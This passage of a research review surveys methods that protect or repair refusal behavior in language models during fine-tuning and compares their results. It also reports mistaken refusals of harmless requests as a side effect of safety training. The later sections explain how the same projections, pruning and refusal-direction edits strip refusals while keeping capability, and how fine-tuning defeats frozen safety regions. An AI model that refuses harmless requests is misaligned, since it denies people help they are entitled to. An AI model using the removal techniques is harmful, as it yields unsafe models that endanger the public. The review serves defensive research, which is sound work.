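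An ablation, which tests the method with parts removed, gives better evidence that the projection was responsible. GRPO with no constraint made the models safe, but they lost much of their general ability. Adding the usual penalty for drifting from the original model prevented most of that loss but also removed much of the safety gain, because the penalty keeps the model close to its old answers, including the unsafe ones. NSPO largely avoided both losses. It was also faster than GRPO with the penalty, taking 85 seconds per step for Llama instead of 108.

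However, both models had already received safety training from their developers, so the results show that NSPO can strengthen existing safety behavior, which may be easier than creating it. The 14 benchmarks also don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, a common side effect of safety training that accuracy in mathematics would not reveal.

*DNAlign* (2026) steers the model as it runs, without retraining it. It applies a null-space projector to the control signals so that they suppress harmful outputs with little effect on neutral knowledge.

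### Projecting against gradients

NSPO holds a layer's outputs fixed on particular inputs. The method that Sun, Zhang and colleagues introduced, OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment), has a looser aim, which is to keep the model's average error on ordinary tasks from rising. Think of all the model's weights as one long vector θ. Let L(θ) be the error on a small set of ordinary examples, and let g be its gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. For a small step s,

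L(θ + s) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀs

so a step at right angles to g leaves the error roughly unchanged. With several sets of examples, OGPSA turns their gradients into directions at right angles to one another, stores these as the columns of U, and replaces the safety gradient g_safe with

g_safe − UUᵀg_safe

This is the same projection that deletes a refusal direction from an activation, applied to a change in the weights. Sun, Zhang and colleagues prove that the projected step reduces the safety error faster than any other step at right angles to the stored gradients.

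OGPSA uses only two sets of reference examples, 200 for helpfulness and 200 for truthfulness. It therefore rules out only two directions among billions, whereas NSPO rules out every direction in which the stored activations extend appreciably. This leaves OGPSA freer to change the weights, but its guarantee is weaker. The formula for L(θ + s) is a first-order approximation, which assumes the error has a constant slope and becomes less accurate as the weights move. OGPSA therefore has to recalculate the gradients during training, every five steps for preference optimization and every 30 for supervised fine-tuning.

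The effect of these updates is clearest on SimpleQA, a set of difficult short factual questions. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 3.3% correctly before safety training and 1.6% after ordinary preference optimization. With OGPSA, it scored 3.4% when the researchers updated the gradients regularly and 1.5% when they calculated them only once, so the outdated gradients did not protect factual recall.

OGPSA also improved the trade-off in the Llama experiment. With preference optimization alone, the model scored 97.7 for jailbreak resistance and 41.2 on IFEval. Adding OGPSA lowered jailbreak resistance to 85.9 but raised the IFEval score to 63.8, so the model kept most of the safety gain and recovered most of its ability to follow instructions.

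The paper's headline figure is less informative because it averages percentage changes across ten benchmarks, which gives small changes in very low scores a large effect. After supervised fine-tuning followed by preference optimization, the average gain in Qwen rose from 34.0% to 42.7% with OGPSA. SimpleQA rose from 0.5% to 3.0%, which accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points. In Llama, the average excluding SimpleQA would have been slightly lower with OGPSA than without it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual benchmarks, which show a real but uneven benefit. In Qwen, IFEval rose from 51.9 to 64.0 with OGPSA, while MMLU fell from 72.1 to 70.6.

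It is also unclear how closely the reference examples must match the abilities a developer wants to keep. With preference optimization, helpfulness examples alone restored the SimpleQA score to only 1.9%, while truthfulness examples restored it to 3.2%. But with supervised fine-tuning, 200 mathematics problems raised it from 0.8% to 3.4%. Perhaps a model trained only on refusals also starts to decline ordinary questions, and any examples of normal answers help prevent this.

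OGPSA removes the part of a safety step that lies along a reference gradient, even when that part would have helped capabilities. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) corrects the step only when safety and reasoning conflict. Suppose the gradient for reasoning tasks is (0, 1). A safety gradient of (1, 1) would also reduce the error on reasoning, so SAVeR² leaves it alone, while OGPSA would cut it to (1, 0). A safety gradient of (1, −1) conflicts with reasoning, and both methods change it to (1, 0).

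When the safety gradient strongly conflicts with the reasoning gradient, projection removes most of the safety signal. For example, a safety gradient of (0.1, −1) becomes (0.1, 0), about a tenth its original length. To avoid this, Sun, Liu and colleagues calculate the reasoning gradient from the examples that conflict least with safety. This preserves more of the safety signal but leaves out the examples that safety training is most likely to harm. They applied the method to reasoning models with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters and report better safety without a loss of general reasoning. Their guarantee is also first-order.

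### How far the guarantee extends

The identity behind AlphaEdit and NSPO is exact, but it covers only the activations in K. Protection for other inputs depends on how closely their activations resemble those in K. The damage to neighboring facts in AlphaEdit shows that 100,000 samples can still leave gaps. In NSPO, however, Qwen scored 83.2 on GSM8K when Niu and colleagues built K from code alone, and 83.1 when they also included mathematics and common-sense questions. Ordinary tasks may share enough directions that a sample of one protects the others, although the test covered only a few abilities.

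The eigenvalue cutoff also affects how much the constrained outputs can change. Suppose K contains (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The smaller eigenvalue of KKᵀ is then about 0.005. AlphaEdit's cutoff of 0.01 would treat that direction as empty and allow changes along it, so the output on (1, 0.1) could shift slightly. NSPO's cutoff of 0.0005 would protect the direction, which in this two-dimensional case would block all learning. With a loose cutoff, the error also grows with the size of the update.

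Niu and colleagues conclude that a lower cutoff or a larger sample preserves capabilities better but makes safety training less effective. The algebra supports this, since both changes shrink the space left for learning. But in their detailed results for Qwen, varying the cutoff between 0.05 and 0.0005 had little effect. MATH scores stayed between 74.7 and 75.1, and the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench stayed between 21% and 23%.

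Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, tested what happens as edits accumulate. They reproduced the original success rates at 2,000 edits, then continued to 10,000. In Llama 3 8B, the share of edits that succeeded fell from 99% at 2,000 to 49% at 5,000, about chance level, and recovered only to 69% at 10,000. The model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. The researchers suspect that the edits had used up the available null space. Even at 2,000 edits, the models often wrote incoherent text, and the researchers could not tell whether the method or a fault in the published code caused this. These results are only indirect evidence about NSPO, which trains one kind of behavior instead of inserting thousands of unrelated facts.

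AlphaEdit also failed on two newer models, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. In Gemma 2, only 45% of edits succeeded, and accuracy on neighboring facts fell from 86% to 55%. Suresh and Hariharan think the cause may be a step that rescales the MLP's output before it enters the residual stream. Rescaling could cause the update to be calculated incorrectly, but it would not by itself break the protection, because an output that the edit leaves unchanged is still unchanged after rescaling.

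The edits also affected refusals. Llama 3 8B's performance on XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, held steady until about 5,000 edits and then fell sharply. This may have been part of the model's general deterioration, but the protected activations came from Wikipedia facts, so the constraint did not directly protect how the model handled harmful requests.

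## How do they protect safety while a model is fine-tuned for another task?

Adapting a safe model to mathematics or medicine poses the opposite problem from the one NSPO addresses. Learning the new task may change how the model handles harmful requests, even if the training data contain nothing harmful. The null-space constraint can still help, but the stored activations must now come from harmful requests. Other methods compare the fine-tuned weights with those of a safer model, or add a correction after training.

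### How harmless data weakens refusals

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Most runs used LoRA on 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets. Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca contain general instructions with answers, while GSM8K and MedQA (medical exam questions) each cover a single subject. The researchers gave each version 288 harmful requests, and another language model judged the answers. In 84 of the 138 versions, fine-tuning raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with by at least 10 percentage points.

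Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests. After training on instruction data, it complied with 34–59% if trained with LoRA and 54–84% if all its weights were trained. After training on GSM8K or MedQA, it complied with at most 1.4%. For example, the model explained how to rob a bank after training on Alpaca but still refused after training on GSM8K. In a subset of the runs that weakened refusals, compliance rose by 22 percentage points, 9 of them within the first 200 training examples.

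But narrow task data is not always safe. Fine-tuning on GSM8K raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2 13B. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) also trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, and its share of unsafe answers on the DirectHarm benchmark rose from 11.3% to 28.3%. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes another method for preserving refusal during fine-tuning, reports a substantial loss of safety for the same model and dataset. The training settings and test requests differed between these studies. Cao and colleagues found that even within one setting, changing only the random seed could shift compliance by up to 26 points. A developer therefore can't infer from the dataset alone that a particular fine-tune is safe.

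Fine-tuned models seem to still recognize harmful requests after they stop refusing them. Zhao and colleagues had found that models represent harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the last formatting token. Cao and colleagues trained linear classifiers at both positions in the original models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned ones. At the end of the request, the classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last formatting token, the separation shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in versions whose refusals had not. The requests that a model complied with had moved furthest toward the harmless side.

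*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the model's output side that turns recognition of harm into refusal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that take audio input. Training on harmless audio chosen for its similarity to harmful content raised the jailbreak success rate from single digits to as much as 87%, although the models could still detect harm. The evidence from Cao and colleagues is correlational, since they did not test whether the change at the last token causes the loss of refusals. Some of the separation at the end of the request was also lost when they tested requests from sources not used to train their classifiers.

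### Guard models can fail as well

Some developers place a guard model, a smaller model trained to classify requests and block harmful ones, in front of the main model. A company may fine-tune the guard model on data from its own field, just as it would a chat model. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models for three passes through 2,000 Alpaca examples. They then gave each model 20 harmful prompts and searched the output for phrases that signal refusal or compliance. They also tested a protective method, FW-SSR (Fisher-weighted safety subspace regularization).

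| Guard model | Refusals before | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with FW-SSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 2B | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| WildGuard 7B | 35% | 5% | 20% |

Granite Guardian neither refused nor complied with any of the 20 prompts. Hossain and colleagues describe its output as incoherent and off-topic. In the model's last layer, the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts fell from 12.19 to 0, which they call a collapse of its safety geometry. They suggest that guard models are fragile because these models concentrate safety in a few directions. But a distance of exactly zero and incoherent text could also mean that this training run broke the whole model.

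The refusal counts are weak evidence. Each prompt changes the rate by five percentage points, and LlamaGuard gave unclassifiable answers to 90% of the prompts even before fine-tuning, probably because guard models normally output a label such as "unsafe" rather than a refusal. WildGuard had a better test, which used four benchmarks and a second model as judge. Its attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and fell to 3.6% with FW-SSR. WildGuard's refusals declined even though the gap between its harmful and harmless activations did not collapse. Measured relative to their spread, the gap was slightly larger after fine-tuning than before. Cao and colleagues found much the same for chat models at the end of the request.

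FW-SSR works on activations. The engineer runs the original model on 80 harmful and harmless prompts and uses singular value decomposition to find 32 directions that distinguish the two groups or along which they vary most. During fine-tuning, a penalty discourages but does not prevent the activations from moving along these directions. The penalty is heavier for directions in which the activations are large, and it grows when the gradient for the new task conflicts with the one for safety.

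### Safe LoRA: keeping updates close to past safety training

An early method used only published weights. Developers of open-weight models often release both a base model, fresh from its first round of training, and the chat version they trained from it. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, subtract one from the other, matrix by matrix:

V = W_chat − W_base

They treat the output directions that V can produce as a subspace related to safety. After ordinary LoRA training has produced an update ΔW = BA, Safe LoRA corrects it in three steps:

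1. Compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of V.
2. For each layer, calculate the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW, treating each matrix as one long vector.
3. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

Suppose V has rows (0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0). Then ‖V‖ = 1, and C equals rrᵀ with r = (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying C by an update with rows (5, 0) and (0, 0) gives an update with rows (1.8, 0) and (2.4, 0). The cosine similarity between the two updates is 0.6, so Safe LoRA would replace the first with the second if the threshold were 0.7. The replacement keeps only the part of the original update along r, which is the part that refusal removal discards.

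In general, C is a fast approximation to a projection. It multiplies each output direction of V by the square of its singular value, divided by ‖V‖, so it gives the most weight to the directions that chat training changed most. These directions may not be related to safety, because V also contains everything else the chat model learned, such as how to hold a conversation. Researchers dispute whether safety has a distinct subspace at all. The new task may also require updates outside the subspace, so Hsu and colleagues correct only some layers. In one experiment, correcting about 11% of the layers was enough in Llama 2 7B, while Llama 3 8B required 35%.

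The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 50,000 Alpaca examples. The model's attack success rate was 86.7% with plain LoRA and 6.7% with Safe LoRA. This comparison exaggerates the danger, because the researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the answer lacked certain refusal phrases. When GPT-4 rated the harm in the answers from 1 to 5, the average was 2.25 with plain LoRA and 1.09 with Safe LoRA, a smaller but still clear difference. On MT-Bench, which rates conversation quality from 1 to 10, plain LoRA scored 5.06 and Safe LoRA 5.62.

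Later tests by other teams were less favorable to Safe LoRA. After training Qwen 2 7B on GSM8K, Djuhera and colleagues found that 25.3% of its answers on DirectHarm were unsafe without Safe LoRA and 22.3% with it. In *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found no effect in Llama 2 7B after training on GSM8K alone, with 8.8% of answers unsafe in both cases.

### GuardSpace: holding the model's response to harmful prompts fixed

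Zhang and colleagues developed GuardSpace, which acts during training and uses harmful prompts to determine what to protect. One part selects which weights to train, and the other restricts how they can change.

For the first, the engineer runs the original model on harmful prompts that it refuses, stores the inputs to each weight matrix W as the columns of X, and computes C = XXᵀ. (Safe LoRA's C is a different matrix.) The engineer then uses the singular value decomposition of WC to rank the components of W by how much they contribute on harmful prompts. For example, suppose W stretches the first axis by 1 and the second by 3. Decomposing W alone would rank the second axis first. But if the stored inputs lie mostly along the first axis, C might have 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and WC would stretch the axes by 100 and 3. The first axis now ranks higher, so GuardSpace would freeze it and train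 the second.

In a real model, GuardSpace takes the 128 components with the smallest singular values, multiplies them by the inverse of C to undo the weighting, and uses the result to initialize the LoRA matrices B and A. It freezes the other components. Ordinary LoRA instead starts from an update of zero.

The second part is the null-space projector P, calculated as before but from harmful prompts. During training the layer computes

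(W′ + BAP)x, where W′ = W − B₀A₀P

and B₀ and A₀ are the starting values. Before the first step the two terms add up to W, so the model begins unchanged. Since PX = 0, the output on the stored prompts is still WX whatever training does to B and A.

The projector provides most of GuardSpace's protection. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on GSM8K with harmful examples making up 10% of the data, then tested it on new harmful prompts. A safety classifier classified 56.0% of the answers as unsafe with LoRA and 3.6% with GuardSpace. The rate was 5.2% with the projector alone and 52.0% with the special starting values alone. Accuracy on GSM8K was 28.0% with GuardSpace and 23.8% with LoRA, so the constraint did not prevent learning.

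When P was built from 120 prompts, 24.8% of answers were unsafe. With more than about 220 prompts, the figure settled at 4–6%. The prompts are easy to collect because they need no written answers.

When the GSM8K training data contained no harmful examples, fine-tuning harmed safety less and GuardSpace helped less. LoRA gave 8.8% unsafe answers and GuardSpace 2.8%. AsFT, which penalizes the part of an update that points away from the difference between chat and base weights, did about as well at 2.4%, though with lower accuracy. Mixing examples of safe refusals into the training data is simpler and gave 5.2% in the same test. In Gemma 2 9B, with 10% harmful data, it matched GuardSpace at 2.8% unsafe answers and kept GSM8K accuracy at 76.2%, compared with 70.2% for GuardSpace and 77.2% before fine-tuning. GuardSpace clearly improves on plain LoRA, but it isn't always better than adding safe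 refusals.

### Constraining weights and activations together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that it is not enough to constrain only the weights or only the activations. Leaving out the layer's nonlinear function, let W be a weight matrix and h its input on a harmful prompt. After fine-tuning, the output is

(W + ΔW)(h + Δh) = Wh + WΔh + ΔWh + ΔWΔh

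The term ΔWh comes from the change in the weights, and WΔh comes from a change in the input. Peng and colleagues drop the remaining term, ΔWΔh, which is small when both changes are small. A null-space constraint on W removes ΔWh but leaves WΔh. Holding the activations steady on some reference prompts controls WΔh for those prompts, but the weights can still change in ways that affect other prompts.

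The first half of this argument does not hold if every trained matrix satisfies the null-space condition exactly, because Δh would then be zero for the stored prompts too. But Peng and colleagues describe their projection for one matrix in each MLP, so changes to other matrices can still alter the input to the projected one. Their projection is also approximate, like NSPO's. A second constraint is therefore useful in practice, but it also relies on sampled harmful prompts and can miss the same kinds of request.

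CWAC (coupled weight and activation constraints) multiplies each gradient for the protected matrices by a null-space projector built from harmful prompts. To constrain the activations, it first trains a sparse autoencoder and selects features tied to refusal. During fine-tuning, each batch of task examples is paired with a batch of harmful prompts, and a penalty applies if those features depart from their original values. The rest of the activation is free to adapt to the task.

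This requires far more preparation than GuardSpace. The autoencoder needs about 100 million tokens of text, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the original model refuses. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on the autoencoder's quality.

CWAC was tested on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and on three tasks: solving GSM8K math problems, classifying news stories and judging the sentiment of film reviews. In Llama 3 8B, the average share of unsafe answers was 66.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 9.8% with CWAC, while task accuracy was 87.2% after ordinary fine-tuning and 87.8% with CWAC. Mistral 7B was the least safe model with CWAC, with 24.2% unsafe answers, compared with 64.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The weight constraint alone kept models safer than most competing methods did, and adding the activation constraint made them safer still.

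Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, weakened CWAC's protection, and the share of unsafe answers rose from 35% to 68%. The protection from an exact null-space constraint on every matrix would not depend on the step size, so the parts of the model that CWAC controls only approximately, or not at all, evidently affect safety.

### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

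A company may discover only after fine-tuning that its model has lost safety behavior, or it may download a fine-tuned model without knowing how it was trained. It then needs to repair the model without repeating the fine-tuning.

Djuhera and colleagues developed SafeMERGE for models fine-tuned with LoRA. It finds suspect layers with Safe LoRA's test, the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW, but does not project them. Instead, it averages the layer's update with one from a second LoRA model trained to refuse:

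ΔW_merged = αΔW_task + (1 − α)ΔW_safe

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The advantage over projection is that the safe update can supply refusal behavior directly, whereas projection can only remove parts of the task update. Training the safe model takes 100 to 2,500 examples of harmful prompts with safe answers, and a developer can reuse it for every task built on the same original model. The user also needs the base and chat weights to calculate C.

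After Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on GSM8K, SafeMERGE reduced its unsafe answers on DirectHarm from 28.3% to 8.8%, below the original chat model's 11.3%. GSM8K accuracy barely changed, from 78.2% to 78.5%. Results were similar in the three other models tested. Selecting layers by the size of the change instead of its direction lowered accuracy to 42.1% and left 17.4% of answers unsafe. Accuracy may have fallen because large updates contain a lot of task learning.

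The threshold needs tuning, since a higher one merges more layers and eventually reduces accuracy. Djuhera and colleagues found good values between 0.6 and 0.8. They also checked that the repaired models kept their general knowledge and ability to follow instructions, but these tests do not measure whether the models had started to refuse harmless requests. That is a particular concern when a model becomes safer than the one it started from.

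Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, measured this side effect. Their method, SDA, estimates a safety direction v once, from the original chat model, as the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts. It then strengthens that direction in the matrices that write to the residual stream of any model fine-tuned from the same original:

W_new = W + λvvᵀW

where λ is a positive number. Glass and colleagues used the same form of edit to make answers shorter. Since the change to each matrix has rank 1, users can store it as a small LoRA file and attach or detach it when they load the model. The repair itself involves no training, and estimating v takes several thousand benchmark prompts but only a minute or two on one graphics processor for a small model.

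Han and Takahashi tested SDA mostly on models that others had published, with varied and often incomplete training records. Some had been deliberately made less safe, and one had never received chat training, so not all the measured losses come from harmless fine-tuning. The table shows average scores for eight models related to Llama 3.2 1B. Higher scores are better in every row, and for harmless requests they mean fewer mistaken refusals.

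| Score | Original chat model | Other models, unrepaired | With SDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 |
| Refusing help with cyberattacks | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

SDA more than recovered the lost safety, but the score for harmless requests fell by about two points. The knowledge scores were too low from the start to show much about side effects. The trade-off was worse in four larger models related to Qwen 3.5 27B. Safety rose by 5.6 points, but the score for harmless requests fell by 7.6 and knowledge by 2.5, so the average of the four scores fell slightly. The average also fell in three of the eight small Llama models.

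Part of the side effect comes from the harmless prompts used to estimate v. The standard set included harmless requests that sound dangerous, so subtracting their average may have moved the repair away from answering such requests. In two models that had responded poorly, using general Alpaca instructions instead changed a loss of 4.8 points on harmless requests to a gain of 1.2 in one model, and a loss of 4.2 to a gain of 4.5 in the other.

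SDA compares well with two other reusable repairs on the small Llama models. SafetyLock, which steers activations at run time, raised safety by 5.8 points but lowered the score for harmless requests by 13.8. RESTA, which adds a vector of weight differences, raised safety by 5.9 points and the harmless score by 1.6. Overall, SDA and RESTA each gained 2.3 points. Differences of this size are uncertain because the three language models that judged the answers by majority vote agreed unanimously on only 22.4% of them, and using just one judge could turn a safety gain into a loss. The prompts used to find the direction and those used for testing were different but came from the same benchmarks, so performance on unfamiliar kinds of request may be lower.

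### Comparing the methods

The table shows results for Llama 2 7B after fine-tuning on GSM8K without harmful examples, except for SDA, whose results are averages over the eight small Llama models. Each arrow goes from the result without protection to the result with it. The figures for Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE come from Djuhera and colleagues, and the others come from the papers that introduced the methods.

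| Method | What it protects | When it acts | What it needs | Unsafe answers (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe LoRA | Output directions changed by chat training | After training | Base and chat weights | 27.8 → 10.2 | 27.4 → 26.2 |
| GuardSpace | Layer outputs on harmful prompts | Before and during training | A few hundred harmful prompts | 8.8 → 2.8 | 24.6 → 26.0 |
| CWAC | Layer outputs and refusal features on harmful prompts | During training | Harmful prompts and a sparse autoencoder | 52.2 → 12.5 | 70.8 → 72.6 |
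| SafeMERGE | Layers that depart from chat training | After training | Base and chat weights, and a LoRA model trained to refuse | 27.8 → 7.5 | 27.4 → 27.0 |
| SDA | One safety direction | After training | Original chat model, harmful and harmless prompts | 49.1 → 40.7 | 7.3 → 7.3 (general knowledge and reasoning) |

Only Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE can be ranked against each other from these figures. Without protection, the same model trained on the same dataset gave unsafe answers 8.8%, 27.8% or 52.2% of the time, depending on the study, and its accuracy in mathematics ranged from about 25% to 71%. The training settings and tests evidently differed too much to tell whether GuardSpace or CWAC protects better. Still, each method reduced unsafe answers in its own tests, usually with little loss in task performance. Most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than ten billion parameters and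 from plainly worded harmful requests.

### Who has to cooperate

All five methods assume that whoever controls the fine-tuned model wants it to stay safe. The simplest case is a company that trains on its own harmless data and wants to avoid weakening the model's safety by accident. The company can also check the result with little computation. Cao and colleagues found that their classifier at the last formatting token could roughly rank fine-tuned versions of one model by how much their refusals had weakened, without having the models generate any answers.

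Some of the methods also help a company that fine-tunes models on data from customers it doesn't trust. A customer may include harmful examples, but the company runs the training and can enforce the constraint. When 20% of the data was harmful in the GSM8K experiment by Zhang and colleagues, 60.0% of answers were unsafe with LoRA and 2.4% with GuardSpace. Peng and colleagues tested CWAC with a larger share of harmful examples, half of the data, and it reduced unsafe answers from 82.0% to 30.8%. A customer who knows the method might also design data to get around it, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge for Safe LoRA.

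Han and Takahashi assume that the attacker can only send prompts to the repaired model, and they explicitly exclude attackers with access to the weights. They tested fixed prompts, not jailbreaks optimized against the repair.

With open weights, everyone who downloads the model has that access. The projector in GuardSpace is part of the training code, so a user can leave it out and run ordinary LoRA. Someone who wants an unsafe model can skip the merging step in SafeMERGE or detach the SDA file. Protection during one round of fine-tuning also doesn't carry over to the next. If a developer trains a model with GuardSpace and publishes the weights, a well-meaning user who then trains it on Alpaca without GuardSpace may weaken its refusals. The developer could publish the projectors too, but each user would have to choose to apply them.

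## Why can the same mathematics remove safety behavior?

GuardSpace keeps a model's outputs on harmful requests fixed while the model learns a new task. Someone could instead keep the outputs on ordinary tasks fixed and change how the model answers harmful requests. The same equations would then remove the model's refusals while preserving its capabilities.

### One constraint, two uses

Let K hold the inputs to a layer whose outputs must stay the same, T the inputs whose outputs should change, and V the new outputs for T. A constrained edit is a change Δ to the weight matrix W that makes

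‖(W + Δ)T − V‖²

as small as possible while keeping ΔK = 0. Niu and colleagues filled K with activations from ordinary tasks because they were training for safety, but the condition concerns only vectors of numbers. It works the same way if K comes from harmful requests or cooking recipes. Swapping the two sets, or reversing the intended change, turns protection into removal.

| Operation | Protection | Removal |
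|---|---|---|
| Keep one set of outputs fixed and change another | Harmful requests stay fixed, a new task changes | Ordinary tasks stay fixed, harmful requests change |
| Keep ordinary tasks fixed and change answers to harmful requests | Toward refusal | Toward compliance |
| Add λrrᵀW to a weight matrix, where r is the refusal direction | λ above zero strengthens the direction | λ = −1 deletes it |

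GuardSpace and SaLoRA, both fine-tuning methods, make the protective choice in the first row. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes SaLoRA as preserving a model's activations on safety prompts. NSPO makes the protective choice in the second row.

The formula in the third row contains no K. Researchers use harmless requests only to estimate r, and ordinary outputs change little because they have only a small component along r. Protective methods use the same estimate. Hossain and colleagues build the safety subspace for FW-SSR from several directions, but they multiply the difference between the mean harmful and harmless activations by five so that it dominates the rest. That difference also defines the refusal direction, so someone could use the subspace built to protect safety behavior to find what to delete.

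Later removal methods adopted constraints that preserve ordinary outputs, including the one from AlphaEdit, as Young describes in a review of the field.

### Weights that matter only for safety

Wei, Huang and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), using Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They asked why a little fine-tuning weakens refusals so easily, and whether only a small part of the model was responsible.

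They compared two sets of examples, harmful requests paired with refusals and general instructions paired with ordinary answers. For each set, they estimated how much each weight contributed to the model's behavior, then selected the weights that mattered for the refusals but not for the general instructions. A second version applied the same idea to ranks, the components of a weight matrix that each produce output along one direction. It used projection to isolate the part of the safety-related output that was at right angles to the output that mattered for general instructions.

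Removing the selected regions, about 3% of the weights or 2.5% of the ranks, raised the attack success rate from 0 to over 90%, though the rate varied with how the researchers tested the model. After one edit to the ranks of the 7B model, the rate was 71% in ordinary use with a system prompt. Without the system prompt, it was 97% with an adversarial suffix and 91% when the researchers changed how the model chose its words. Average accuracy on six reading and reasoning tasks stayed at 58% after the edit.

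The result for individual weights was less clear. Removing just under 3% of them raised all three attack success rates to nearly 100%, but Wei and colleagues report only that accuracy stayed above 50%. Guessing would score about 38% on these tasks, so the model may have lost a noticeable part of its ability. The team also counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, so the success rates don't measure whether the answers were useful.

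When the researchers used the same scores to remove the weights that contributed least to refusals, the model became slightly harder to attack and its accuracy stayed above 50%. Removing 10% of the weights at random reduced accuracy to below 50% and made the model less safe.

### Shared directions limit both sides

Wei and colleagues also removed the weights with the highest safety scores without first excluding those that mattered for general instructions. The 7B model stopped refusing, but its accuracy fell to about 35%. Deleting only the most safety-related rank, out of 4,096, reduced accuracy to 38%. Both figures are close to chance, so such a model is of little use to someone who wants competent help with a harmful task.

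The constraint ΔK = 0 can conflict with a desired change because it lets Δ act only on the part of an input outside the subspace that K spans. Suppose an input t has length 1, and its part outside that subspace has length 0.1. To produce a given change in the output on t, the smallest allowed Δ must be ten times as large as it would be without the constraint. This Δ will also have a large effect on any other unprotected input that extends in the same direction as the outside part of t. If t lies entirely inside the protected subspace, no allowed Δ can change the output on t.

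If harmful and ordinary requests share most of their directions, protecting ordinary tasks leaves little room for developers to add refusals or for attackers to remove them. Young notes that shared directions may block a removal edit for this reason.

### Freezing a located safety region

If refusals depend on a small set of weights, a company could try to protect this behavior by freezing those weights during fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues tested this in the 7B model by freezing the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuning the rest on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples. The table shows the attack success rate after fine-tuning.

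| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing part of the model helped when fine-tuning used only ten examples. With 50 or more, it made almost no difference, even though the frozen part was far larger than the 3% whose removal had been enough to stop refusals. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

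The removal experiment showed that the original model needs certain weights to refuse, but it did not establish whether refusals can also disappear without changes to those weights. In the earlier small example, a model refuses when signals of violence, fraud and hate add up to more than 3. Freezing the weights that produce these signals would not stop fine-tuning from raising the threshold in a later layer.

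Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, observed this kind of shift in six newer models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 100 harmful examples until it almost never refused. They then copied activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time, to find the depth at which refusals returned. Finally, they froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning. Even then, the models refused at most 3% of harmful requests, compared with at least 91% before any fine-tuning.

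When fine-tuning could change only the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the depth at which copying the original activations restored refusals moved from the middle of the network to near the end. The first run had also changed the later layers, but the model refused when it received the original activations, so those changes were not enough to stop refusals by themselves. The later-layer changes in the restricted run were enough, so the location of the damage depended on which weights fine-tuning could change.

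Freezing still had some value. In OLMo 2 13B, it reduced the share of unsafe answers after fine-tuning from 89–95% to 23–63%, because many answers that were not outright refusals contained warnings or were otherwise safe. It also helped when only 5% of the data was harmful. The frozen Llama model then learned its task and still refused 74–92% of harmful requests, but with 15% harmful data it refused only 8–14%. A company could therefore use freezing against a few harmful examples that enter its data by accident, but it would not stop a person who chooses how many to include.

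The region is also hard to identify consistently. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) applied four published methods, including the one from Wei and colleagues, to ten different sets of safety examples. They measured overlap as the number of weights a method selected for all ten sets, divided by the number it selected for at least one. With the scores that Wei and colleagues used to isolate safety weights in Llama 2 7B, the overlap was 29–42%. It fell to 17–24% when Li and colleagues excluded weights that mattered for general instructions. The measure is strict, since a weight doesn't count as overlapping if the method leaves it out for even one set. But a developer who froze the region found with one set would leave many weights unfrozen that the method would have selected with another.

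### Moving last and trying again

Developers and attackers can use the same algebra, but a developer must choose a defense before publishing the weights. An attacker can study those weights, choose a response, and start again from the original file if the attack fails.

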